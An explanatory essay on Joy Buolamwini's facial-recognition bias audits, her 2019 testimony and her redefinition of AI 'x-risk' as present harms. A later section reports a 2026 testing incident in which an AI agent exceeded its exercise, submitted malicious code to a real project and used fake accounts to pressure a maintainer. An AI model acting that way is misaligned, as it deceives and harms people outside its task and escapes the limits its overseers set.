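# Joy Buolamwini on existential risk and the present harms of AI

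## Buolamwini's audits and her testimony to lawmakers

Joy Buolamwini is a computer scientist who tests commercial AI systems for bias. In 2016 she founded the Algorithmic Justice League, an organisation that documents the harms of AI and campaigns against them. She has since become one of the better-known participants in a dispute about which dangers of AI should come first. Existential risk, or x-risk, means a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. People who worry about it usually have in mind AI more capable than today's. Present harms are injuries and losses caused by AI systems already in use, such as a false arrest or wrongly denied medical care. Many people take both seriously, and the argument is mostly about priority, because money, researchers and lawmakers' attention are scarce. The evidence for present harms comes from documented cases,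 while the evidence for existential risk is largely reasoning about future systems.

Buolamwini came to the dispute through concern about AI's present harms. In *Artificial Intelligence*, her written testimony to the House science committee, Buolamwini (2019) recalls a coding project from 2015–16, when she was a master's student at MIT. The face-tracking software she had borrowed worked on her lighter-skinned colleagues, but it detected her own face consistently only when she put on a white mask. The code package included no warning that it might work better on some people than on others, and she had no access to the data behind it. She uses the term "coded gaze" for the way a technology comes to reflect the priorities and prejudices of the people who shape it.

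### The Gender Shades audit

The mask episode led to Buolamwini's master's thesis and later to a paper with Timnit Gebru, then a researcher at Microsoft. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) was an algorithmic audit, a systematic test of how an AI system performs, in this case across groups of people. The products tested labeled a photographed face male or female but did not identify the person. Police mostly want software that matches a face against a stored collection, and this difference later became a point of contention.

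Buolamwini and Gebru first checked two existing photo collections that developers used for testing. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% and 7.4%, so a product could fail on most of them and still score well overall. The researchers therefore built their own collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries ranked high for women's share of parliamentary seats, and their populations are towards opposite ends of the range of skin tones. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new collection.

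Racial categories vary between countries and over time, and people within one category can have very different skin, so the researchers labelled skin type instead. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Three annotators, including the two researchers, labelled the portraits, and a surgical dermatologist supplied the definitive skin types. The researchers then grouped types I to III as "lighter" and IV to VI as "darker", so that an error of one step would usually not change a portrait's group. They acknowledged that the scale is skewed, since three of its six types can apply to people whom others perceive as white. They labelled gender in the same binary terms as the products, based on names, titles and appearance.

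In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives each group's error rate in per cent.

| Service | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

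Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the faces but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the mistakes. A buyer who saw only the first column would have missed this and thought all three products respectable. Skin tone alone does not explain the pattern, because Face++ did slightly better on darker men than on lighter men but very badly on darker women. Buolamwini took the idea of looking at combinations of traits from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who showed in 1989 that US courts had repeatedly rejected discrimination claims by Black women because the courts examined race and sex separately.

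Some of the African portraits had lower resolution and more varied poses, which could have caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analysed South Africa separately, because its photographs were consistent and 91 of its 437 legislators had lighter skin. Microsoft's service made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but mislabelled 23.8% of darker-skinned women. This largely rules out photo quality as an explanation but doesn't establish the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru noted that darker skin might be correlated with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training data.

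### The follow-up and Amazon's objection

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on newer versions of the three services and added two companies that the first audit left out, Amazon and Kairos. The three original companies had all released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates on darker women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's service still misclassified 31.37% of darker women, against 8.66% of faces overall, and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%, against 6.60%. The contrast suggests that publicly naming companies pushes them to fix such errors, though five companies are too few to prove it and some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Still, the improvement shows that the large gaps of 2017 were not a fixed limit of the technology.

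Amazon publicly objected to the study. By Buolamwini's account, two of its executives, Matthew Wood and Michael Punke, tried to discredit it with false claims, including that she had not made her method available. She answered that the method had been public since her 2017 thesis, and more than 70 researchers signed an open letter defending the work. Amazon's better argument was that the audit tested gender labelling, not the face matching that police use. The distinction is sound, and the table above can't be used to work out a false-match rate. Buolamwini replied, in effect, that a guess between two labels has an even chance of being right, while a matching system has to pick one face from thousands or millions. This is a reason to demand tests of matching systems, but it isn't enough to predict the results, because companies train the two kinds of system for different tasks.

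In June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its service, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed it. The audits had helped draw public attention to the subject, but the timing suggests that the protests were the immediate cause of these decisions.

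The audit figures describe products that companies sold in 2017 and 2018, so they don't show how products on sale in 2026 perform. On face matching itself, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests such systems, reported in December 2019 that many algorithms produced far more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, though the algorithms differed widely. That result is also years old, but it suggests that the concern about matching was reasonable when Buolamwini took it to Congress.

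### The testimony of May 2019

Buolamwini's written testimony to the House Oversight Committee, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)* (Buolamwini, 2019), is dated 22 May 2019. Some accounts give the date as "2019–2020", possibly because the hearing was the first of a series, but the document is not evidence that she testified again in 2020.

Most of her testimony concerns people whom face-based systems had harmed or were about to affect. Amara Majeed, a student at Brown University, received death threats after facial recognition software wrongly linked her to the Easter bombings in Sri Lanka. Ousmane Bah, an 18-year-old, was suing Apple for a billion dollars over being misidentified as a thief. Police in South Wales published figures on their system, which US departments had not done comparably. There, 91% of the system's identifications were false, and the force had stored the faces of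 more than 2,400 innocent people. Buolamwini also described 134 tenants in Brooklyn who were fighting a face-recognition entry system, transgender drivers whose accounts Uber had reportedly deactivated, and a New Zealander of Asian descent whose passport photo was rejected by an automated checker that registered his eyes as closed.

These are individual cases, some of them allegations in lawsuits, so they cannot show how common such errors were. Buolamwini knew this, and part of her complaint was that no US law required anyone to collect the figures needed to find out.

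Buolamwini told the committee that error rates for women with skin types "associated with blackness" had reached 47%, which is higher than any figure in the table above. That number comes from a breakdown of women by individual skin type, whereas the table pools three types. She also gave the maximum error rate for lighter men as .08%, but the figure in the paper is 0.8%. The slip makes the gap look larger than it was, though the actual gap, 0.8% against 34.7%, was already large.

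She mainly asked for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition and related analysis until lawmakers, working with the affected communities, had adopted rules for it. She also wanted companies to get customers' explicit consent before using the technology on them, vendors to report bias and accept outside testing, and NIST to publish results for combined groups such as darker-skinned women. She asked for legal protection for auditors as well, because some methods of testing commercial systems arguably broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. Voluntary restraint had made little progress, and very few vendors had signed a pledge she helped launch in 2018. She also co-wrote a proposal, listed among the Algorithmic Justice League's research, for a federal office that would sort facial recognition technologies into categories on the model of the Food and Drug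 Administration.

Buolamwini's audits measured error rates, but her May testimony shows that a sufficiently accurate product would not satisfy her. "Regardless of accuracy", she wrote, authoritarian governments, advertisers and personal enemies can abuse face-based tools. A system that recognises everyone equally well is also better for tracking everyone. Software that can judge skin tone reliably can help police pick people out by skin tone, and she cited a report that IBM had used New York police footage to develop a video search of that kind. At the June hearing she said that the same detection software that keeps a car from hitting a pedestrian could help an armed drone target one.

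Buolamwini was describing two kinds of harm, one from mistakes and one from abuse. Better training data and honest testing reduce the harm from mistakes, but the harm from abuse can grow as the technology improves, and only limits on use address it. This is why she asked for a moratorium and not simply for an accuracy standard. She was already worried in 2019 about systems that work, as are people who fear advanced AI, though the dangers she had in mind were surveillance and targeting by humans.

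### The testimony of June 2019, and Jack Clark's

The science committee's hearing of 26 June 2019 covered AI in general, and Buolamwini's written statement for it ranges more widely. An Oxford researcher had found that the 24 best pedestrian-detection methods missed children more often than adults. A celebrated system for spotting skin cancer had gone through its evaluation on images of mostly lighter skin. A screening tool for child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, flagged poor families more readily than better-off ones. She added the idea of an "exclusion overhead", the extra time and effort that a system demands of people its designers did not have in mind; one transgender Uber driver reported more than 100 identity checks in 18 months. (The statement also contains her word "excoded", for people whom AI systems harm or put at risk.)

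Her most distinctive request this time was a tax of 0.5% on the annual revenue of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Apple, which she expected to raise $4.4 billion for independent research and for people whom AI had harmed. The proposal stemmed from the dispute with Amazon. Amazon was by then co-sponsoring government research grants on fairness in AI, and she told the committee that this made her less inclined to apply for them.

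Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, sat on the same panel. The transcript, in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), shows that he and Buolamwini agreed on much. Clark also raised the failures of facial recognition on darker skin. He asked for regular government testing, perhaps through NIST, to find what AI systems were bad at and "who they're failing". He also wanted better documentation of datasets and more money for research that joins computer science to law and the social sciences. Buolamwini wanted all of this too. They differed over the role of companies. Clark hoped to bring industry and academia together, and thought developers might enjoy competing to build the least biased system. Buolamwini wanted a tax on the largest firms, research funding beyond their influence, and review boards that included members of affected communities.

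Their reasons also differed, as became clear when Representative Don Beyer asked what happens when AI runs the rest of our lives. He called this "the Skynet question", after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Clark answered that AI systems would become more capable and autonomous, and that measuring today's systems would build the institutions needed to assess more powerful ones. His case for testing therefore addressed both present harms and long-term risks, which is some evidence that the two need not compete for remedies, at least when the remedy is measurement. A moratorium on police use or a fund for injured people addresses only present harms.

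Beyer then asked Buolamwini whether people should worry about consciousness emerging in AI. She replied that this worry "sometimes misses the real-world issues of dumb AI", and returned to the pedestrian detectors that overlooked children. Beyer thanked her but said that good leaders also had to consider the long term. Representative Brad Sherman, more bluntly, compared humanity, about to meet a superior intelligence of its own making, to the Neanderthals, and said that cars hitting children were no reason to dismiss the larger danger. His objection is logically sound, because a badly trained detector in 2019 is no evidence about what AI might do decades later. But Buolamwini's point was about which problem was already killing people, and she had not quite claimed that the detectors' failures said anything about the long-term danger.

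This exchange is the closest she came to discussing existential risk at either hearing. Neither written statement mentions human extinction, loss of control over AI, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental work. The May hearing was about facial recognition and civil rights, so the omission there means little. The June hearing's topic was broad enough to include long-term risk, and she left it out. The closest passage in the June statement is about teaching. It recommends that computer science courses use real cases and not "theoretical abstractions of hypothetical harms". Beyer's question to her was about consciousness, and no member asked her directly whether AI could cause human extinction.

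## What Buolamwini means by "x-risk"

By 2023 existential risk from AI was in the headlines, and Buolamwini (2023) addressed it directly in a few paragraphs of chapter 12 of *Unmasking AI*. *MIT Technology Review* published the passage as an excerpt that October. Buolamwini makes four claims in it, and argues for some much more fully than others.

Buolamwini starts with weapons. She writes that AI does not belong in them because of the lethal danger, but not because she believes that AI systems "by themselves" pose an existential risk as superintelligent agents. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces the argument for that belief mainly to the work of Nick Bostrom. It relies on two ideas. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not have good aims. The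 second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. In Bostrom's illustration, a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips kills people to stop them from switching it off, or uses their bodies as raw material. Buolamwini says she doesn't share the belief, but she doesn't argue against either idea in this passage.

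She next claims that AI can kill without being superintelligent. She mentions software that wrongly marks someone as a criminal suspect, police robots, and self-driving cars that fail to track pedestrians. The claim is true, and people who fear superintelligence have no reason to deny it. But it is about individual lives and so, as Representative Sherman objected in 2019, it gives no reason to dismiss the larger danger.

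Buolamwini then writes that existing AI systems with demonstrated harms are more dangerous than hypothetical "sentient" ones "because they are real". She also makes a separate claim, that talk of hypothetical harms draws resources away from existing ones. The word "sentient" is a weak point because Bostrom's paperclip maker doesn't have to feel anything, so doubts about machine consciousness don't weaken his argument.

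Finally, Buolamwini claims that AI systems can also "kill us slowly" when institutions use them to refuse people health care, housing or work. She bases her own meaning of "x-risk" on this claim.

### The excoded

Buolamwini writes that x-risk makes her think of people whom AI systems are harming or may harm, and of the risk of being "excoded". She explains the word through examples. A hospital's triage software leaves a patient without care, or a clinical algorithm rules out a life-saving transplant. A lender's software refuses a loan, an employer's filter discards a job application, and a tenant-screening program keeps someone out of a flat. In The Markup's 2023 interview *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice*, she added the cases of Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Randal Reid, whose false arrests she attributed to AI.

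The term covers harms ranging from a refused loan to death, and Buolamwini told The Markup that "we can all be excoded", so it can't be used to count victims or rank harms by severity. In each case, an institution lets software decide a matter of great importance to someone who had no say in how the software works. She thinks marginalised people are more likely than others to end up in that position.

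One of Buolamwini's cases shows most of the steps from an algorithm to an injury. On WIRED's *AI Horizons* panel in December 2023, she described a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealthcare over a program that the moderator identified as nH Predict. Allegedly, the program forecasts how much care a patient should need, and the insurer relies on the forecast and declines to pay for more. The patient can then appeal, pay privately or leave, and a sick person without savings may have little choice but to leave. In Buolamwini's words, such people "get kicked out of the hospital sooner than is necessary". Any injury comes later, for example when someone who still needed nursing falls at home or develops an infection that nobody notices.

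She said the lawsuit alleges that the algorithm was inaccurate for about 90% of claims, but she did not explain which decisions the plaintiffs had counted. If they counted only refusals that patients appealed, the error rate for all decisions could be much lower, because people tend to appeal the refusals that look wrong. Insurers also refused claims long before they had such software, so to blame the program one would have to show that human reviewers would have decided better, or that automation let the company refuse more people than it otherwise could. The case makes slow killing by algorithm plausible, but it doesn't give a number of deaths.

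### Structural violence

Buolamwini takes the idea of slow killing from the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, who used "structural violence" to mean harm that occurs when institutions and social arrangements keep people from meeting basic needs. Galtung's test was whether the harm was avoidable. If a patient dies of tuberculosis today because they can't get existing medicines, the death counts as violence even if no one intended it. A tuberculosis death in the eighteenth century was a misfortune, since nobody could have cured the disease.

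The concept covers harm that occurs without any malicious person or machine. In the insurance case, the programmers may have built what the client ordered, the insurer's staff may have followed policy, and the hospital may have discharged a patient whose cover had ended. On the panel, Buolamwini contrasted such harm with bombs and guns, which everyone recognises as violence. Her point is that a list of AI's dangers limited to dramatic events will leave out many deaths.

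Galtung's idea of structural violence resembles existential risk in that both count lost potential. Galtung measured harm by the gap between how lives go and how they could have gone. Kasirzadeh, following the philosopher Toby Ord, takes existential risk to include an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. But Ord is concerned with the potential of humanity as a whole and with losses that nobody can ever make good. A patient who dies after an early discharge loses everything, and structural violence can explain why that is a grave wrong, but the death isn't an existential risk in Ord's sense because humanity carries on.

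### Her exception for autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding to fire, are the only AI that Buolamwini wants banned for fear of mass killing. In the book she endorses the demands of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and says that governments can adopt them without making a "hyperbolic" jump to sentient systems that destroy humankind. On the WIRED panel she argued that killing becomes easier as it becomes more abstract and the killer more remote. She also cited a letter, written before she entered the field, in which a thousand researchers called for a ban.

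Buolamwini made a piece called "AI, Ain't I a Woman?" to let audiences feel what misclassification is like. In an interview with WHYY, *If you have a face, you have a place in the conversation*, she recalled that defence ministers from every EU country saw it before a discussion of lethal autonomous weapons. Her audits bear fairly directly on such weapons, because a system that mislabels faces is poorly suited to deciding whom to shoot. Greater accuracy would presumably not satisfy her, though, just as it did not with facial recognition.

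On the panel, she said that militaries were already using AI to select targets, with known civilian deaths. An officer may still make the decision when software proposes targets, so her example is evidence that AI plays a part in killing more than evidence about the weapons she would ban. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, went further on the same panel, saying that drones were already making the decision to kill.

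The ban fits awkwardly with a strict preference for demonstrated harms, because it is partly meant to stop weapons before armies build or widely use them. The most natural way to reconcile the two is to read "real" more loosely, so that it includes dangers that follow from technology and decisions we can already see, though Buolamwini doesn't say this explicitly. Angela Nguyen, in a student review also titled *Unmasking AI*, takes the weapons as proof that existential risk comes from present human decisions and not from a hypothetical superintelligence. Her claim is stronger than Buolamwini's passage, which describes the weapons as lethal but doesn't say that they could end humanity.

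She gave a shorter version of the same position when IEEE Spectrum (2024) asked for her opinion on superintelligent AI "posing an existential risk to our species". She answered that the x-risk that concerned her was "the x-risk of being excoded". She then mentioned autonomous weapons and "kill decisions", followed by people dying slowly for lack of health care, housing and economic opportunity. She did not say whether superintelligent AI might threaten the species. Strickland reports in *Why AI should move slow and fix things* that she answered by email, so she had time to choose her words, and the omission was probably deliberate.

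### Weighing certain harm against unlikely harm

Is a demonstrated harm more dangerous because it is real? An invented example helps. Suppose one AI system is certain to harm 10,000 people, and another has a 0.1% chance of harming all 8 billion people alive. Expected harm is the number of people affected multiplied by the probability. For the first system it is 10,000. For the second it is

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000.

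By this measure the unlikely harm is 800 times as large as the certain one. The certain harm is larger only if the probability of the unlikely one is below 10,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or 1 in 800,000. The example also favours Buolamwini's ranking by treating all harms as equal. If the 10,000 suffer false arrest and the 8 billion die, that threshold is lower, and giving weight to future generations lowers it further.

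She could defend the ranking by arguing that the probability is that low. Her word "hyperbolic" suggests she thinks catastrophe is very unlikely, but "very unlikely" can mean one in a thousand or one in a million. She gives no figure and no argument for a probability that low.

She could instead distrust the 0.1% as a guess. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and Kasirzadeh notes that data on unprecedented risks can be scarce or unreliable. "Because they are real" fits this reading well, and such distrust would be natural for someone whose own research measures error rates. Distrusting the estimate is a good reason not to treat 8 million, which is 0.1% of 8 billion, as a finding, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. Someone who can't tell whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in ten million can't rule out one in a thousand.

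Or she could reject the sum as the wrong way to decide. If police wrongly arrest a man, a court doesn't turn him away because the money spent on his case might save more lives elsewhere. He has a claim against those who wronged him, and a larger risk elsewhere doesn't weaken it. Her text supports this argument more than the others. Her examples concern a "you" who loses a transplant, a job or a home, and she worries that the burdens of AI will fall mostly on people who are already marginalised. On the WIRED panel she recalled telling President Biden about Robert Williams, whom police falsely arrested in front of his two young daughters. Justice for people like Williams is a serious reason to deal with present harms first, but not a reason to call those harms more *dangerous*, as she did.

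She could also argue, though she doesn't, that decisions about where to spend money should depend on how much harm the money would prevent. Suppose the same budget would either spare all 10,000 people for certain or reduce the 0.1% chance by a thousandth of its value. The second option spares 8,000 people in expectation, so the money would do more good spent on the certain harm after all. People can inspect and repair systems that exist, and the fall in error rates after Gender Shades suggests that pressure can help. Whether work on existential risk is so much less effective is an empirical question that the passage doesn't address.

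### A different question, or a wider one

Someone can accept everything Buolamwini writes about false arrests and denied care and still believe that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, or can reject both. Her use of "x-risk" therefore changes the subject of IEEE Spectrum's question. She does this openly, by telling readers what she thinks of when she hears the term, and the move has some merit.

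Part of the case for Buolamwini's redefinition concerns who gets to use the word "existential". The word carries urgency, so applying it only to some dangers implies that the rest can wait. Kasirzadeh cites a 2023 CNN interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, Buolamwini's co-author, were not "existentially serious". Mitchell complained on the WIRED panel that mostly privileged white men had claimed the term for a view that ignored everyone else's work. She proposed speaking of a right to existence, which would cover both a single death and the death of the species. Buolamwini's redefinition makes sense as a protest, but this argument doesn't establish what advanced AI will do.

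Mitchell also argued, more substantially, that any catastrophe would have a path leading up to it and that people were already on it. Kasirzadeh gives a careful version of this idea, distinguishing two kinds of existential risk. People usually picture a *decisive* risk, in which the catastrophe is one abrupt event. In an *accumulative* risk, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh's model is greenhouse gases, where each emission is minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

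The mechanism starts with different AI systems causing local damage in different places. The damage spreads through the links between economic, political and military institutions, and disruptions from separate sources reinforce each other. Society gradually loses its capacity to correct itself, and a shock it would once have absorbed becomes fatal. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2040, years of AI-made propaganda, insecure devices, mass surveillance and lost jobs have weakened public trust and economic stability. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, disinformation turns the panic into unrest, hospitals and communications fail, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars when governments can no longer coordinate.

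If something like this is possible, present harms and existential risk are not separate subjects, and Buolamwini's attention to surveillance in particular seems to address both. This is the best reply available to her, but it is only a partial one. Kasirzadeh lists Gender Shades among studies of discrimination but notes that not all social risks have existential implications. Mass surveillance has a clear place in the scenario, but it is much harder to see how a refused transplant, terrible as it is, brings civilisation closer to collapse.

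Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can become global, but poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, which is what makes a risk existential. Kasirzadeh answers the complaint that such a process is too complex to predict by arguing that complexity is a reason to monitor it, and calls for simulations to develop the hypothesis further. The accumulative catastrophe is still hypothetical, so Buolamwini's ranking would put it below the harms that feed into it. Kasirzadeh doesn't use it to dismiss the risk from superintelligence, and recommends central control of advanced AI alongside monitoring of the slower risks.

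### What has become less hypothetical since 2023

Some AI behaviour that was largely theoretical when Buolamwini wrote has since occurred. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise on a simulated network when some of the AI agents acted against real people outside it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in the worst case, a model called Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer refused the code, and the institute found that no real-world harm resulted. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), by the model's developer, Anthropic, states that the model's unsanctioned actions "impacted real people and organizations". The two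 statements are compatible, since a maintainer who has to fend off fake accounts is affected but not necessarily harmed.

Nobody had instructed the model to deceive anyone. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, described the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task, of a kind that had until recently been "largely theoretical". This is a small real instance of what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, which is that a system with an ordinary goal will take harmful steps because they seem useful.

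The conditions were unusual in that the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards against misuse, and in some runs faulty instructions made the task look impossible by the intended route. It was also unclear whether the model had thought the people were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this in simulated replications, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model's reasoning often treated its targets as simulated, on grounds the researchers judged invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. Believing it was all a simulation therefore looks like a weak excuse, though one set of tests can't show how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

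No superintelligence was involved, which fits Buolamwini's point that AI can be dangerous without it. A maintainer whom an AI agent tries to trick could count as excoded under her broad definition. The incident changes the contrast between real and hypothetical, because the deceptive behaviour is now real, though the injury did not happen and human extinction is as hypothetical as it was in 2023. If only demonstrated harm counts, the incident gives no reason to move such systems up her list, but it does if the reasoning behind her weapons ban applies and it is right to act once the means of harm are in view.

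## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Ranking demonstrated harms above hypothetical ones has practical consequences, because a ranking helps to decide where money and lawmakers' time go. In chapter 12 of *Unmasking AI*, Buolamwini writes that minimising existing harms by calling hypothetical existential ones more important "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". This is the diversion argument. She gives it one sentence, which can be spelled out like this:

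1. Money and lawmakers' attention are limited.
2. When influential people say that hypothetical harms matter more than existing ones, some of the money and attention moves to the hypothetical harms.
3. Existing harms then go unaddressed, or get less than they otherwise would.

Almost everyone agrees that attention is limited, but people disagree about whether concern about extinction draws it away from other problems, and from which ones. That concern might take money from audits of police software or from malaria prevention, or it might bring in donors who would not have given to either. It could also make lawmakers more interested in AI generally.

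Her claim is also narrower than the common complaint that talk of extinction is a distraction. She objects to people who use extinction to minimise present harms, so her objection doesn't apply to someone who warns about both. Some prominent people have minimised present harms. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of how AI safety research treats racial harm, cites a 2023 interview with Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks. Asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter".

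### The sponsor's dinner and effective altruism

Buolamwini makes the argument while telling a story about a dinner. In February 2018 she presented Gender Shades at New York University, at a new conference on fairness and accountability in computing. That evening one of the sponsors gave a dinner in a private room. The host told the guests they were all part of a battle over the direction of AI, and added, "We hold power." Buolamwini answered that not everyone there had the same power, "certainly not the same power as you". She noticed that the senior scholars who wanted the sponsor's money looked nervous.

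Later in the evening, a guest urged everyone to use AI for the good of people in Africa. Timnit Gebru, who had come from Ethiopia as a refugee, objected to outside experts "parachuting in ideas". Margaret Mitchell questioned the sponsor's plans for health data, and the host left before dessert.

Buolamwini uses the dinner to ask who decides which problems AI should solve, though nobody in this account mentions extinction. She includes herself among the people who decided badly. As a student, she built tablet software for health surveys in Ethiopia, then found that the tablets had no keyboard for Amharic, the language health workers needed.

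She then turns to effective altruism, the movement to do the most good with given resources, which she encountered as a Rhodes Scholar at Oxford and at first found enticing. She objects that it counts how many people benefit without fully considering injustice, and gives little weight to what can't be counted. She adds that giving to well-chosen charities leaves in place the power relations and company practices that made the charities necessary. She also describes the movement's shift from mosquito nets towards longtermism, the view that we have a strong duty to protect future people, who may number in the trillions. She accepts caring about descendants, which she calls an old tradition, but thinks that protecting them means dealing with "present and addressable dangers". She also wonders whether powerful people's real fear is of being marginalised themselves.

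That last remark is speculation about motives, and she presents it that way. The rest is a serious criticism of how the movement sets priorities, but it doesn't show that money or attention has moved away from work on present harms.

### Her challenge to AI companies

Buolamwini also challenges companies that say they fear existential risk. She writes that they could show "a genuine commitment to safeguarding humanity" by not releasing the tools they say could end it.

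This is a reasonable test of sincerity, because warnings cost a company little and withholding a product costs it revenue. If a company says its product might kill everyone and sells it anyway, people will suspect that the warning is advertising. But failing the test doesn't prove insincerity. The company may think that its current product is safe and only later ones will be dangerous, or that a more careless rival would take its place if it stopped selling. The second excuse is very convenient for the company, but its leaders may still sincerely believe it.

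The challenge doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Smoking causes cancer even if the doctor who warns against it smokes. Many people outside the companies also argue that AI poses an existential risk, and some have asked for much the same as Buolamwini. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, which would go further than not releasing them.

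### Arguments about a shared cause

Brauner and Chan (2023) replied to the diversion argument in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an essay published in TIME in August, two months before Buolamwini's book came out. They had helped with a one-sentence statement, published in May, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Most signatories, including the two of them, were academics who did not work for industry. The objection Brauner and Chan heard most often was that the statement distracted from present harms.

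They answer that both problems share some root causes. One is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended. For example, a program meant to give care to the patients who needed it most used past spending as a measure of need. It discriminated against Black patients because the health system had spent less on them. Another cause is that competition and weak accountability reward organisations for deploying AI before they have checked it properly. The Dutch tax authority, relying on AI-generated risk profiles, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty.

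Brauner and Chan propose public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more public money for research outside industry. They would also avoid lethal autonomous weapons. Buolamwini had already asked for several of these measures, and the essay cites audits of facial recognition as proof that auditing works. Money spent on these measures could therefore serve both causes. Nguyen, who has experience in both AI safety and technology ethics, also thinks the two are compatible.

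The shared causes don't cover everything that worries Buolamwini, though, since police can abuse a face recognition system that works as intended. Brauner and Chan acknowledge that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction, and where it does, someone still has to divide the budget between them. Their essay shows that the two kinds of work can share resources, but not how often they do.

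The peer-reviewed argument that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms has a similar gap. In *AI and the falling sky* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2024), Jecker, Atuire and colleagues argue that extinction makes such good headlines that people give it too much weight and give too little to biased diagnoses, misinformation and lost privacy. They add that technology executives have a conflict of interest when they lead public debate on AI ethics, and that longtermism's leading advocates are too similar to one another to represent all humanity. They also think it inconsistent to halt AI over existential risk while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections. Even so, they want existential risk taken seriously alongside other concerns.

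All this explains how attention could shift, but Jecker and colleagues don't measure whether it did. One of their figures is weak evidence that it didn't. In a 2023 *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists, 58% said that AI tools could entrench bias or discrimination in data, so most were still worried about bias despite the headlines about extinction. However, the poll was about AI in science, where extinction would not naturally come up.

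The definition of "AI safety" could divert attention in a more specific way. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers a scenario in which the term means only catastrophic harm from future systems. Research on present harms would then automatically lose priority, and politicians looking for safety experts would pass over the people who study those harms. Company policy already resembles this in one respect. According to Silva and Oduro, the frameworks that leading developers use to decide when a model is too dangerous concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most, except NVIDIA's and Cohere's, have no trigger for racial discrimination. This is some of the better evidence for Buolamwini's view, although a company may handle discrimination under another policy, and might have left it out of these frameworks even without talk of extinction.

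### Experiments on public opinion

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk diverts the public's attention from present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. All participants then rated various possible outcomes of AI.

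As one would expect, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows their effect on ratings of *immediate* harms. If the headlines diverted attention from those harms, the effect would be negative.

| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
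| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

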